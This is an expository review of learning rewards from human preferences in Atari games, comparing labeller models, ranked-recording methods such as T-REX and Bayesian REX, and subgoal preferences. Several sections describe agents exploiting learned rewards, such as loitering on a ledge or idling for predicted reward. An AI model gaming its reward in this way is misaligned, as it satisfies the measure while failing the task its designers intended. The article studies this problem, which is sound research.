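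Human labels were also less precise in Q\*bert and Hero, but this mattered less. In Q\*bert, the reward model trained on them did not distinguish between covering one block and covering two in a short clip. Its predictions over 1,000 decisions still followed the score well.

### Later studies with human labels

Careful filtering may make human labels more dependable. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected crowdsourced labels on about 15 million steps of recorded play across 30 tasks, and filtered the answers twice to remove unreliable ones. Agents trained on these labels performed competitively with those trained on well-designed programmed rewards. This result is for the tasks overall, so it does not show whether human labellers would now do better in Breakout or Montezuma's Revenge. The agents also learned from fixed recordings, so they could not develop new behaviour during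 labelling, the way the 2018 agent did when it dropped the ball.

For *OPRIDE*, 15 people with gaming experience compared clips from five Atari games, again from fixed recordings. The method had the best results of the algorithms tested on all five games, but the experiment did not compare human labellers with programs that generate labels.

In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people rate the agent continuously while it plays (for five minutes in a bowling game), and the program converts their ratings into preferences. The study reports results for all 50 evaluators and separately for the best 15, chosen by their scores on cognitive tests. Reporting both is a useful precaution for Montezuma's Revenge, where a few careless labels can do a lot of damage.

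### Should labellers look ahead?

The 2017 instructions told contractors to choose the clip in which better things happen, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, and to "only decide on actions you actually witness in the clip." Ibarz and colleagues likewise told their labellers to judge only the visible outcome.

This rule makes sense because the two clips usually start in different places, and labellers shouldn't prefer a clip just because it starts next to the key. The rule also matches the formula used to train the reward model, which adds up only the rewards inside each clip. It does little harm in Pong or BeamRider, where an action and its result are often close together in time.

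Judging clips only by the rewards and deaths they contain works badly for Montezuma's Revenge. If Panama Joe walks towards the key in one clip and stands still in the other, neither clip contains a reward or a death, so a labeller who follows the rule strictly should call a tie. The labels would then give no more information about the route than the game's score. The 2018 labellers evidently did look ahead, since they favoured exploration, but the training formula treated their judgements as if they were about rewards already earned.

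It might be better to ask labellers whether the player's position improved during the clip. They would then give a clip credit for the player walking to the key, but not for the player starting next to it.

### Rewards or good decisions?

The standard formula assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, known as its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the amount of future reward that a player gives up by not playing as well as possible. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip with $L$ decisions is

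$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^L V^*(s_L)\Big].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the total future reward that the best possible play would earn from situation $s$, $r_t$ is the reward at moment $t$, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The clip starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_L$. The probability of preferring clip A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\text{regret}(A)-\text{regret}(B)}}.$$

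The two earlier clips from Montezuma's Revenge both start 70 decisions from the key and last 25 decisions. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, as in Ibarz and colleagues' agent, and the key gives a reward of 10, then the key's discounted value at the start of each clip is $10 \times 0.99^{70} = 4.95$, ignoring all later rewards.

The clip in which the explorer walks towards the key by the best route has zero regret. Standing still delays the key by 25 decisions, which reduces its value to $4.95 \times 0.99^{25} = 3.85$. The standing clip therefore has a regret of 1.10, and the formula gives a 75 percent chance that the labeller prefers the walking clip. The partial-return model gives 50 percent, because the rewards in each clip sum to zero. The value of 10 is arbitrary, and a higher value would describe a more consistent labeller.

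The example depends on delay reducing the return. With $\gamma = 1$, the explorer who stands still could collect the key later for the same return, so both clips would have zero regret. A regret model for this game therefore needs discounting or a small penalty for each time step.

The two models can also predict different preferences when both clips contain rewards. In one clip, Ms. Pac-Man might eat five dots while running into a corridor that ghosts are about to close off. In another, she eats two dots and escapes. The partial-return model predicts that a labeller will prefer the first clip. The regret model predicts the second, if getting trapped would lose Ms. Pac-Man more points than the three extra dots are worth. A person who judged by regret could teach the agent to avoid traps, even though the points in a short clip don't reflect the danger.

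Knox and colleagues tested the models with a simple delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. The player drives a van to a destination worth 50 points, with a small penalty for each move and a 50-point penalty for hitting a sheep. Workers recruited online learned the rules and rewards, played the game, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

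The partial return model had an average loss of 0.62 on choices that had not been used to fit it, and the regret model had 0.57. Guessing gives 0.69. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 54, 57 and 50 percent for the choice the person made. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well.

In another, more convincing test, the researchers looked at pairs of clips with the same difference in reward and found that people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more. When the researchers trained reward functions on the human labels, both models led to near-optimal driving with enough data, but the regret model did so more often with little data.

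There is similar evidence from robotics. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed five volunteers clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of the volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect.

One problem with the regret model is that it assumes labellers recognise good decisions, which a newcomer to Montezuma's Revenge may not. It also requires an estimate of the best possible play under every reward function tried during training. Knox and colleagues found a fast approximation for their grid and expect that researchers can extend it to harder problems, but the estimate is hard to make in Montezuma's Revenge because the agent can't find good play.

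*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a model that depends less on the labeller's expertise. It values each clip by the reward within it plus the reward the labeller expects afterwards. Marklund and Van Roy show that a program can work out the labeller's goals from choices between clips even when those expectations are wrong.

### When the formula misreads the labels

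Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that if people judge decisions but the reward model is trained as though they add up rewards, it learns an approximation of the advantage. The advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, so it is zero for the best action and negative for every other.

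This mistake can be helpful because the agent would learn whether it was on the right path before reaching the key. Every good step towards the key would have an advantage of zero, and every wasted step a negative one. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. In their grid worlds, agents also learned faster from an approximate advantage than from the true reward.

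Comparisons of equally long clips can't determine the overall level of the learned rewards. If the rewards are slightly too high, an agent can earn unlimited reward by going in circles without ever finishing the task. If they are so low that every circle loses reward, the agent tries to end the task as soon as possible, even when it should continue.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest number. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the better agent was the one expected from the argument about circles.

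The Atari experiments were open to the same problem. The researchers hid the ends of games and rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero, so the agent could earn reward indefinitely from any behaviour that the reward model rated above average. This probably contributed to the reward pits in Montezuma's Revenge.

The Atari reward models also took only screens as input, not actions, so they could more easily learn that a place was good than that a decision was. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses this case, assuming that people take the future into account when they compare single moves from the same situation, but that the program is designed as if they do not. With unlimited data, the learned reward for a situation then equals its long-term value, apart from a constant. A ledge next to the key would earn a high reward even though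 standing there achieves nothing.

They show how badly this can go in an example with three places. The agent waits in the first, gets a reward of -1 for passing through the second, and gets a large reward in the third before returning to the first. If the large reward is 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average, a full round takes about 102 steps and earns about 0.19 per step.

Suppose the learned reward for the second place is 1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, a full round earns about 0.21 per step, while staying in the second place earns 1. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

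Marklund and colleagues expect this problem when the agent can rarely revisit the true reward but can stay near it indefinitely, and they discuss the 2018 Atari agents as a real case. The first room of Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions, because the key disappears once the explorer takes it but the ledge remains. The same kind of shaping is much safer in Enduro, because a driver who closes in on a car will soon pass it, and there is usually another car ahead. Ms. Pac-Man is probably somewhere in between. A labeller might reward waiting beside a power pill, but the ghosts would soon force the agent to move.

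### Training people to fit the formula

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the formula to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They showed some people each clip's partial return or regret, taught others to calculate one of these, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. Each experiment had a control group without the change.

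| Change | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret | Learned reward better than control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the calculated value | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes | Regret only |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No | Both |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small | Not significant | Both |

Showing people the calculated value is impractical because it requires already knowing the reward. Training is practical, but people who had learned to calculate regret did not apply it measurably better in a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the cause, and these people did report more difficulty concentrating. The control group already followed the regret model more closely than trained people followed the partial return model, which is further evidence that judging decisions comes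 more naturally than adding up rewards.

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret. Only the question about immediate outcomes made a statistically significant difference, and the effect was small.

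The 2017 Atari instructions resemble the question about immediate outcomes. In Montezuma's Revenge, that question would produce more ties, so asking about decisions looks more promising. But if only the question changed, training would still treat the answers as comparisons of summed rewards, which risks creating reward pits.

Ms. Pac-Man is also difficult to label because the ghosts are unpredictable. A player can make a bad decision and escape by luck, so a labeller has to decide whether to judge the decision or the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied a similar case by adding tunnels that send the van to a random place. With ten people per group, neither reworded question shifted answers significantly towards its intended model. One, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was supposed to make people consider the expected outcome after the clip, but it shifted answers significantly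 towards the regret model.

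## Rewards learned from fixed recordings of play

Labelling during training requires people to be available for as long as the agent learns. It would be more convenient to collect all the labels first, fit one reward model, and leave the agent to train on it. Researchers could also use existing recordings of people playing Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man. However, the agent soon plays in ways that the recordings don't show.

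### What happens when the labels stop

Christiano and colleagues tried learning rewards from fixed recordings on their Atari games, collecting all 5,000 simulated labels at the start. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. An untrained player loses almost every rally, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model fitted to such clips can learn only the penalty for losing a point.

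For each game, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run, which had learned from a full schedule of labels, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward models kept receiving labels during training, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose as the true score fell.

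These models had labels from an entire run, so a shortage of late labels can't explain this failure. But those labels covered only one agent's play, and a new agent probably finds different weaknesses in the models. Ibarz and colleagues add that the predictions were less accurate over 25 decisions than over 1,000, so an agent can exploit rewards that come at slightly the wrong moment. If a model predicts a reward just before the explorer touches the key, the total for a normal run is still right, but an agent could repeatedly step towards the key and back, earning the predicted reward each time.

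New labels close such a loophole in several steps:

1. The agent discovers that stepping back and forth earns a high predicted reward, and repeats it.
2. The behaviour fills a growing share of the agent's play, so it appears in more of the randomly drawn clips.
3. The labeller compares some of these clips with other play. A simulated labeller finds no points in them, so it prefers the other clip or calls a tie.
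4. The program refits the reward model. If the model had rated the stepping clip 3 higher, a preference for the other clip gives a loss of about 2.4, and a tie gives about 1.2. Lowering the prediction for stepping reduces either loss.
5. The agent relearns from its stored play with the corrected rewards, and tries something else.

In Montezuma's Revenge, most of these corrections would be ties. Ties help here by lowering the predicted reward for stepping to that of any other fruitless behaviour, though they do little to lead an agent to the key.

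Correcting a loophole with new labels takes time. On the full schedule, the labeller judged roughly 53 new pairs per 100,000 decisions at the start of training and five at the end. If a tenth of the clips show the loophole, 18 percent of pairs compare it with something else, or nine or ten useful pairs per 100,000 decisions early on and about one at the end. If the agent only exploits the loophole, both clips in every new pair show it, and comparing them can't lower its value relative to better play, so the labels have to arrive while the agent's play is still varied.

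### Rewards from ranked recordings

Some researchers accept a reward that stays fixed once learned, and try to learn a better one from the start. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, start with 12 recordings of poor play, ranked from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, is meant to learn what makes the better recordings better, so that an agent can outperform all of them.

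A ranking of 12 recordings shows which recording is better in each of the 66 possible pairs. For most games, the program cuts 6,000 pairs of excerpts from the recordings, with each excerpt 50 to 100 observations long, and labels the excerpt from the higher-ranked recording as better. It fits the reward model to these labels with the usual Bradley-Terry formula. A new agent then trains on that reward for 50 million frames with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm.

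This procedure produces no ties, even when neither excerpt contains a point, because the label comes from comparing the whole recordings. Many labels are wrong, however, since the better player may be standing still in the chosen excerpt. Brown and colleagues never let the better recording's excerpt start earlier in the game than the other excerpt. This avoids comparing a good player's opening with a weak player's later progress, and it favours rewards that rise as the game advances.

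The main experiment used recordings of partly trained agents, ranked by the true score. In a second version, crowd workers watched pairs of recordings and chose the better performance. The table gives the results of both versions and the share of pairs that the crowd ranked correctly.

| Game | Best recording | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking | Crowd accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
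| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

With true rankings, the agent beat the best recording in seven of the eight games. These scores somewhat overstate the agent's typical performance, because each is the average for the best of three training runs.

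In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner, much like the rewards learned in 2017 from labels collected only at the start of training. In Q\*bert, the agent found a repeatable way to score that no recording had shown, which was to lure the enemy Coily off the edge of the pyramid. The predicted rewards in Q\*bert matched the true scores poorly, so an agent can score well even with an inaccurate reward model.

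### Novice play of Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on both games that Verma and colleagues later proposed. They used novices' recordings from the Atari Grand Challenge, a public collection of human play. For each game, they removed recordings with duplicate scores, sorted the rest by true score, and selected 12. The rankings therefore came from the true score rather than from people comparing the recordings by eye.

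| Game | Best novice | Average novice | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275.0 | 0.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,360 | 818.3 | 550.7 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 439.6 | 6,869.2 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290.0 | 1,092.0 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864.3 | 20,000.2 |

T-REX failed on both Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, and in Ms. Pac-Man it scored above the random-play average of 307 but below the average novice. Brown and colleagues point out that both games require the player to find a way through a maze while balancing different objectives, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. Hero, where T-REX also scored zero, is similar.

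All 12 recordings of Montezuma's Revenge had different scores, so ties can't explain T-REX's score of zero. Their average of 1,275 points also means that some of the novices got well beyond the first room, where the maximum is 400. The agent may have failed even with a good reward model, because T-REX uses recordings only to learn a reward and its agent starts with random moves. It has to find the key by itself, which similar algorithms rarely do even when trained on the true score. The 2018 agent that reached 3,000 points had also copied the demonstrator's moves.

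The Ms. Pac-Man result is better evidence about the learned reward, because agents given the true score make good progress in that game without special exploration. But the experiment didn't include an agent trained on the true score with the same settings, so the algorithm could still partly explain the result.

The way T-REX scales rewards may be a weakness. It passes each prediction $x$ through the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns a prediction of 0 into a reward of 0.5 and never exceeds 1. If uneventful moments have a prediction of 0, surviving two of them earns at least as much reward as any single event, including catching a ghost. The same scaling did no harm in Q\*bert, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

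### Testing a reward on an agent that does nothing

A single fitted reward gives no warning of where it is unreliable. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, replace it with a large collection of rewards that all fit the rankings reasonably well. In this method, Bayesian REX, a neural network first turns each stack of four screens $s$ into a list of 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$. Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, so its total for a game is

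$$\sum_{s} w\cdot\phi(s) = w\cdot\Phi,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $\Phi$ is the sum of $\phi(s)$ over the game. The program calculates $\Phi$ once for each recording. It then tries random changes to $w$ and is more likely to keep those that fit the rankings well. It can produce 100,000 candidates in about five minutes on a laptop.

To evaluate a policy, the program plays 100 games with it, averages their $\Phi$, and multiplies that average by each candidate $w$ to get a range of predicted totals. Brown and colleagues report the mean of these totals and a cautious value that 95 percent of them exceed.

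Agents trained on the average reward beat the best recording in all five games tested. The more useful experiment evaluated a policy that never pressed a button and had a true score of zero in every game. The table compares this policy with the best of four partly trained agents.

| Game | Trained agent, average | Trained agent, cautious | Idle policy, average | Idle policy, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
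| Beam Rider | 57.6 | 31.5 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest | 55.8 | 25.3 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |
| Enduro | 526.2 | 192.9 | 245.9 | −31.7 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5 | 63.8 | 18.8 | 3.8 |

In three of the five games, the average prediction was higher for doing nothing than for playing. The cautious value made this error visible in Beam Rider, but not at all in Seaquest. In Breakout, the cautious value was misleadingly low, at −370.2 for an agent that actually scored 401, far better than any play in the recordings.

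Game length explains much of this. In Seaquest, the idle policy lasted 99,994 steps and the trained agent about 2,265. Dividing the average predictions by these lengths gives about 0.025 per step for both. The learned reward therefore hardly distinguished playing from idling. It could still rank the original recordings fairly well, because better players usually survive longer.

Adding one or two recordings corrected the rewards. In Seaquest, adding one ranked recording of the idle policy lowered its average prediction from 2,471.6 to −321.7. In Breakout, the researchers added one recording of the idle policy, ranked worst, and one of the 401-point agent, ranked best. The idle policy's prediction fell to −5.0, and the good agent's cautious value rose to 289.1. These additions serve the same purpose as renewed labels, but a researcher has to guess or discover the bad behaviour first.

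The same error could occur in Montezuma's Revenge because the explorer can stand on the first ledge indefinitely. Adding a recording of an idle game would be an easy precaution. In Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts soon catch an idle player, as the aliens do in Space Invaders, so the error is less likely.

Game length can still distort a comparison between active players. In Space Invaders, a person who hid behind a barrier and scored nothing received a higher predicted total reward than one who shot every other column of aliens and scored 315. The order was correct when Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each game.

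### Crowd labels on fixed Atari recordings

Yuan and colleagues went further and trained the agent itself only on fixed recordings. The Atari part of their Uni-RLHF collection covers Boxing, Breakout, Enduro, Pong and Q\*bert, with 2,000 labelled pairs of two-second clips per game. The workers who labelled the clips first played each game for at least ten minutes. The agent used conservative Q-learning, which discourages actions that are rare in the recordings by lowering their estimated value.

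| Game | True reward | Simulated labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q\*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 314 |

Crowd labels gave higher averages than simulated ones in all five games, but the difference was large compared with the variation between the three runs only in Breakout. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that are not reflected in the score. For example, in a Breakout clip where no brick breaks, a person can still see that the player is about to miss the ball.

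This is the opposite of the 2018 Breakout result, where human labels misled the agent. The new instructions were to prefer the clip in which more points were scored, which may have stopped workers from overvaluing hits.

It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the learned reward. Yuan and colleagues avoided expert recordings because imitating them would have been enough, but an agent could also learn a good deal by copying the medium-quality recordings they used instead. Their Atari comparison has no score for plain imitation. In Pong, both learned rewards did better than the true one, so reward accuracy evidently did not limit the agent.

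Training on fixed recordings protects against some reward hacking, but it also prevents discovery. An agent trained this way on Montezuma's Revenge would need recordings that already show the keys and the routes between rooms. *OPRIDE* has the same restriction because it also used fixed recordings.

### Inspecting a reward model

Researchers can look for errors in the learned reward before training an agent on it. The simplest method is to plot the predicted reward against the true score for many stretches of play. If the model is right, the points lie on a rising straight line. The line's slope and intercept don't matter, because comparisons can't determine them.

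Brown and colleagues plotted predicted reward against true score for T-REX, including play much better than any of the 12 recordings. The predictions followed the true score well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and less well in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. A good match is only modest evidence that the learned reward is sound. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues found a reasonable match for their most successful simulated-label run, yet a new agent trained on the frozen reward model still exploited it. The plot covered only the old agent's play, and a new agent can play differently. Training also pushes it towards behaviour that the model scores far too highly.

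Brown and colleagues also tested which parts of the screen affect the predicted reward, by covering small patches one at a time and measuring how much the prediction changed. In Breakout, most of the effect came from the bricks. In Space Invaders, the model predicted the highest reward for a screen with no aliens left and the barriers intact, although no recording had reached such a screen. The player's ship had little effect on the prediction. This method can reveal that a model doesn't respond to the key in Montezuma's Revenge, but it can't show that the reward predicted for the key is correct.

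A distance measure condenses the comparison into one number. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two rewards over a sample of moments, a common choice is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 when the rewards agree up to scale and a constant, and 1 when they are exact opposites. EPIC, a measure that Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, first removes a kind of reward shaping that cannot change the best policy. For example, a model might add reward for each step towards the key and subtract it again for each step back. Plain correlation treats this as an error, while EPIC does not.

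Both measures require the true reward, so they suit benchmarks better than tasks without a score. They also depend on the sample. If nobody collects a key in the sampled play from Montezuma's Revenge, the true reward is zero throughout and the correlation is undefined.

### Why a small error can lead to a bad policy

The reward model's average error on the recordings can be very small even when the agent's policy is bad. Suppose one moment in 10,000 shows the explorer beside the key, and the model predicts a reward of 1 there instead of 0 but is right everywhere else. Its average error is 0.0001. An agent that settles beside the key receives a predicted reward of 1 at every moment but never scores.

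A short calculation shows what is missing. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error on the recordings. Suppose that neither the truly best policy $\pi^*$ nor the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises predicted reward visits any situation more than $C$ times as often as the recordings do. For each of these policies, the predicted and true average rewards then differ by at most $C\varepsilon$. Since $\hat\pi$ has the highest predicted reward, its true average reward $J$ satisfies

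$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2C\varepsilon.$$

For the agent beside the key, $C$ is at least 10,000, so the bound is at least 2, which is too large to guarantee anything if all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a more general result in 2024. If a given set of data covers every situation, a small enough error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic distributions of data on which a reward model can achieve that error and still produce a bad policy.

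Renewed labels help because they come from the agent's recent play, which keeps the labelled situations close to the ones it visits. Conservative learning achieves something similar by keeping the agent close to the recordings. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play almost never visits the places that a good policy needs to reach, so $C$ is very large unless the recordings come from people or agents who already reach them. In Ms. Pac-Man, even weak players cover much of the maze, but they may rarely save a power pill until several ghosts are near.

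## Experiments that add stated knowledge or language-model judgements

Comparing clips is a slow way to tell an agent to fetch a key, because the labeller knows from the start what Panama Joe should do but can only pick the better of two clips. Several research groups have tried also giving the agent names for the things that matter, subgoals, whole plans, or the answers of a language model that can judge far more pairs than a person could.

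### Telling the agent or comparing clips

Soni and colleagues call comparisons "unnecessarily cumbersome" when a person can state the preference, as with the storage area in their Minecraft task. The user tells their system, PRESCA, that the agent can pick up a broken ladder only inside the storage area, and PRESCA uses this fact to find good screens to ask about. The agent acts at random until it picks up a broken ladder, and the screen just before the pickup must show the storage area. Short random walks from there produce more screens that probably show it, while screens from random play elsewhere mostly do not.

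With a simulated user who made no mistakes, PRESCA needed 303 labels on single screens. The agent then completed its task on all ten maps without entering the storage area, while an agent trained on the original reward always entered it. When the closest concept the system already recognised was two or three causal steps away, PRESCA needed about 380 labels, and the user also had to outline the relevant part of 15 or 30 screens. The experiment did not include an agent trained on comparisons, so it did not measure how many comparisons the stated preference saved.

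On Montezuma's Revenge, this procedure would depend on random play reaching the key. If that happens once in 100,000 decisions, as in the earlier illustration, collecting the 40 starting examples PRESCA used for its target concept would take four million decisions, or about 74 hours of play. An emulator can produce that much play without human effort. But recognising the places near the key doesn't teach the agent to reach them reliably.

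Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), though from the same research group as Soni and colleagues, argue in *Relative Behavioral Attributes* that most goals are neither completely explicit nor purely tacit. Someone who wants a household robot to walk quietly at night can't define a natural gait, but can ask for softer movement or smaller steps.

The system learns from about 200 labelled clips how strongly a piece of behaviour shows each attribute. The developers provide these labels once. A user then watches the agent and asks for more or less of an attribute, and the system adjusts the reward until the user is satisfied.

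Guan and colleagues tested this on a walking robot, a robot arm, a lane-changing car and a snake, with 20 target behaviours for each. Successful trials took about 3 to 12 corrections on average, depending on the task and the version of the system. Ordinary preference learning needed about 85 to 160 comparisons on three of the tasks and succeeded in only one of 20 trials on the snake. Because the system also needs labels from its developers, it reduces the total amount of human feedback only if enough people use it.

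All four tasks use continuous control, but the idea would suit Ms. Pac-Man, where a person who can't write a rule for how close a ghost may come could still ask for more caution. The first room of Montezuma's Revenge leaves much less to adjust, because almost any way of bringing the key to the door will do. The two positions are compatible, since a person can state the goal and use some form of feedback for whatever the statement leaves open.

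### Symbols that help interpret comparisons

Stated knowledge can also make each comparison more informative. In *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2022) tested this on an eight-by-eight grid, where the agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the bottom right. A simulated labeller compared eight-step clips and preferred the one in which the agent was closer to the goal on average. Eight symbols described the agent's position, one for each edge and corner.

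The method adds two terms to the reward model's loss. The first is an early version of the attention targets that the researchers later used in Hindsight PRIOR. For the second, a separate network takes both clips as input and predicts the label, and the program measures which moments affected that prediction most. The reward model then learns to give those moments more weight. Both terms use the symbols instead of the agent's raw observations.

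With these additions, 40 labels were enough to learn the task, while PEBBLE needed 96. With 40 labels, PEBBLE had learned that squares nearer the goal were better, but it predicted a positive reward everywhere, which gives an agent a reason to keep wandering instead of finishing. Knox and colleagues described this problem with the overall level of rewards.

When Verma and Metcalf forced all predicted rewards to be zero or below, both methods found the best route. Much of the reduction in labels therefore probably came from getting the overall level of the rewards right, which a designer could also do by hand for a task that should end quickly. A version of the method without symbols also reached the goal, though its rewards were less accurate. The symbols provide little information in this grid, since all eight are false on the 36 of 64 squares that touch no edge.

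The researchers also mention a similar advantage over PEBBLE on a variant of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, but they give no scores or label counts. The result is encouraging because Montezuma's Revenge is one of the games in the 2023 proposal. Without figures, though, we can't tell how many labels the symbols saved or how much of the original game's difficulty the variant kept.

### Choosing the next subgoal

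Bougie and Ichise (2021), in *Hierarchical learning from human preferences and curiosity*, had people compare subgoals instead of clips. The agent's upper level picks a subgoal, a saved screen such as one with the explorer at the key, and a separate lower-level policy for each subgoal learns the joystick moves to get there. A person sees the current screen and two possible subgoals, and chooses which one the agent should pursue next. The Bradley-Terry formula is the same as before, except that it uses one predicted number for each subgoal in place of a clip's summed rewards.

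This question avoids two problems with clips. Both subgoals start from the same situation, so neither benefits from a lucky starting point. Labellers can also give a useful answer before the agent has scored, because anyone who has played the first room knows that the key comes before the door. They are judging a decision, which people tend to do anyway if the regret model is right.

The agent finds the subgoals itself. Its lower-level policies receive a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar screens, and the program saves as subgoals the screens that the agent has visited several times and whose novelty has dropped sharply. In the first room, these subgoals closely resembled an expert's list and included picking up the key.

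Three friends and colleagues of the researchers tried each task for an hour before giving answers. They answered only when the reward model's predictions were uncertain, up to 3,000 times per Atari run. At the reported average of 1.6 seconds per answer, 3,000 answers take about 80 minutes. The table shows scores in Montezuma's Revenge after 100 million steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Score |
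|---|---|
| Human preferences between subgoals | 19,914 |
| The same, with 5% wrong answers | 18,657 |
| The same, with 10% wrong answers | 16,569 |
| Preferences from a newcomer to the game | 16,125 |
| Human preferences, with 20% wrong answers | 15,028 |
| Simulated preferences | 13,125 |
| Human preferences, with randomly chosen subgoals | 12,698 |
| Game score and curiosity, without subgoals | 8,152 |
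| Game score only | 1,259 |

The best result is more than four times the human reference of 4,753 and far above the 3,000 points of the 2018 agent that used demonstrations. But the upper level of the agent also trained on the game's own score, with a weight of 0.7 against 0.3 for the human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that preferences between subgoals can improve an agent that already trains on the score, but not whether they could replace the score.

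The comparison with simulated preferences gives the best estimate of how much human preferences added. The simulated preferences came from a network that used the agent's past scores to predict how well the agent would do after choosing each subgoal. The network used no information beyond the game's score, and the agent still reached 13,125 points. With human preferences, the agent scored nearly 6,800 points more, probably because people could look further ahead than the network. The two-level design and the curiosity bonus must account for much of the rest of the score.

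When ten percent of the answers were wrong, the score fell only moderately, by about 17 percent. Bougie and Ichise suggest that the agent could correct the mistakes from its own experience, which is easier when it sees the true score.

The newcomer did well despite knowing only the controls. In 500 further situations, the newcomer was unable to choose between the subgoals 29 times and unable to name the best joystick move 118 times. The newcomer's answers differed from the expert's in 5 percent of the subgoal comparisons and 12 percent of the moves. Choosing a subgoal evidently requires less skill at the game than demonstrating how to play it.

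The study did not include Ms. Pac-Man, where useful subgoals are harder to define. For example, clearing the lower left corner might be a good subgoal until a ghost enters that corner a second later.

### A written plan for the first room

A person can describe the task in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge fully enough that no comparisons are needed. In *Knowledge-Based Sequential Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Lyu (2019) gave a planning program six places or objects: the middle platform, the right door, a spot to the left of the skull, two lower ladders and the key. Lyu also specified rules for how moving between them changes the situation, and predefined 13 subtasks to cover the moves.

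The planner arranges subtasks into a plan, and a deep reinforcement-learning agent practises each subtask. Another component tracks which subtasks the agent can perform reliably, so the planner stops using those that prove too hard. The agent learned ten of the 13 subtasks. One of the three it did not learn was going directly from the lower right ladder to the key. The final plan used seven subtasks to go from the middle platform to the key by way of both lower ladders, back the same way, and on to the door.

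The agent found a plan for collecting the key after about 500,000 samples and earned the room's full 400 points after about 1.5 million. Hierarchical DQN, a two-level agent without a symbolic planner, could not reliably earn 400 points even after about 2.5 million.

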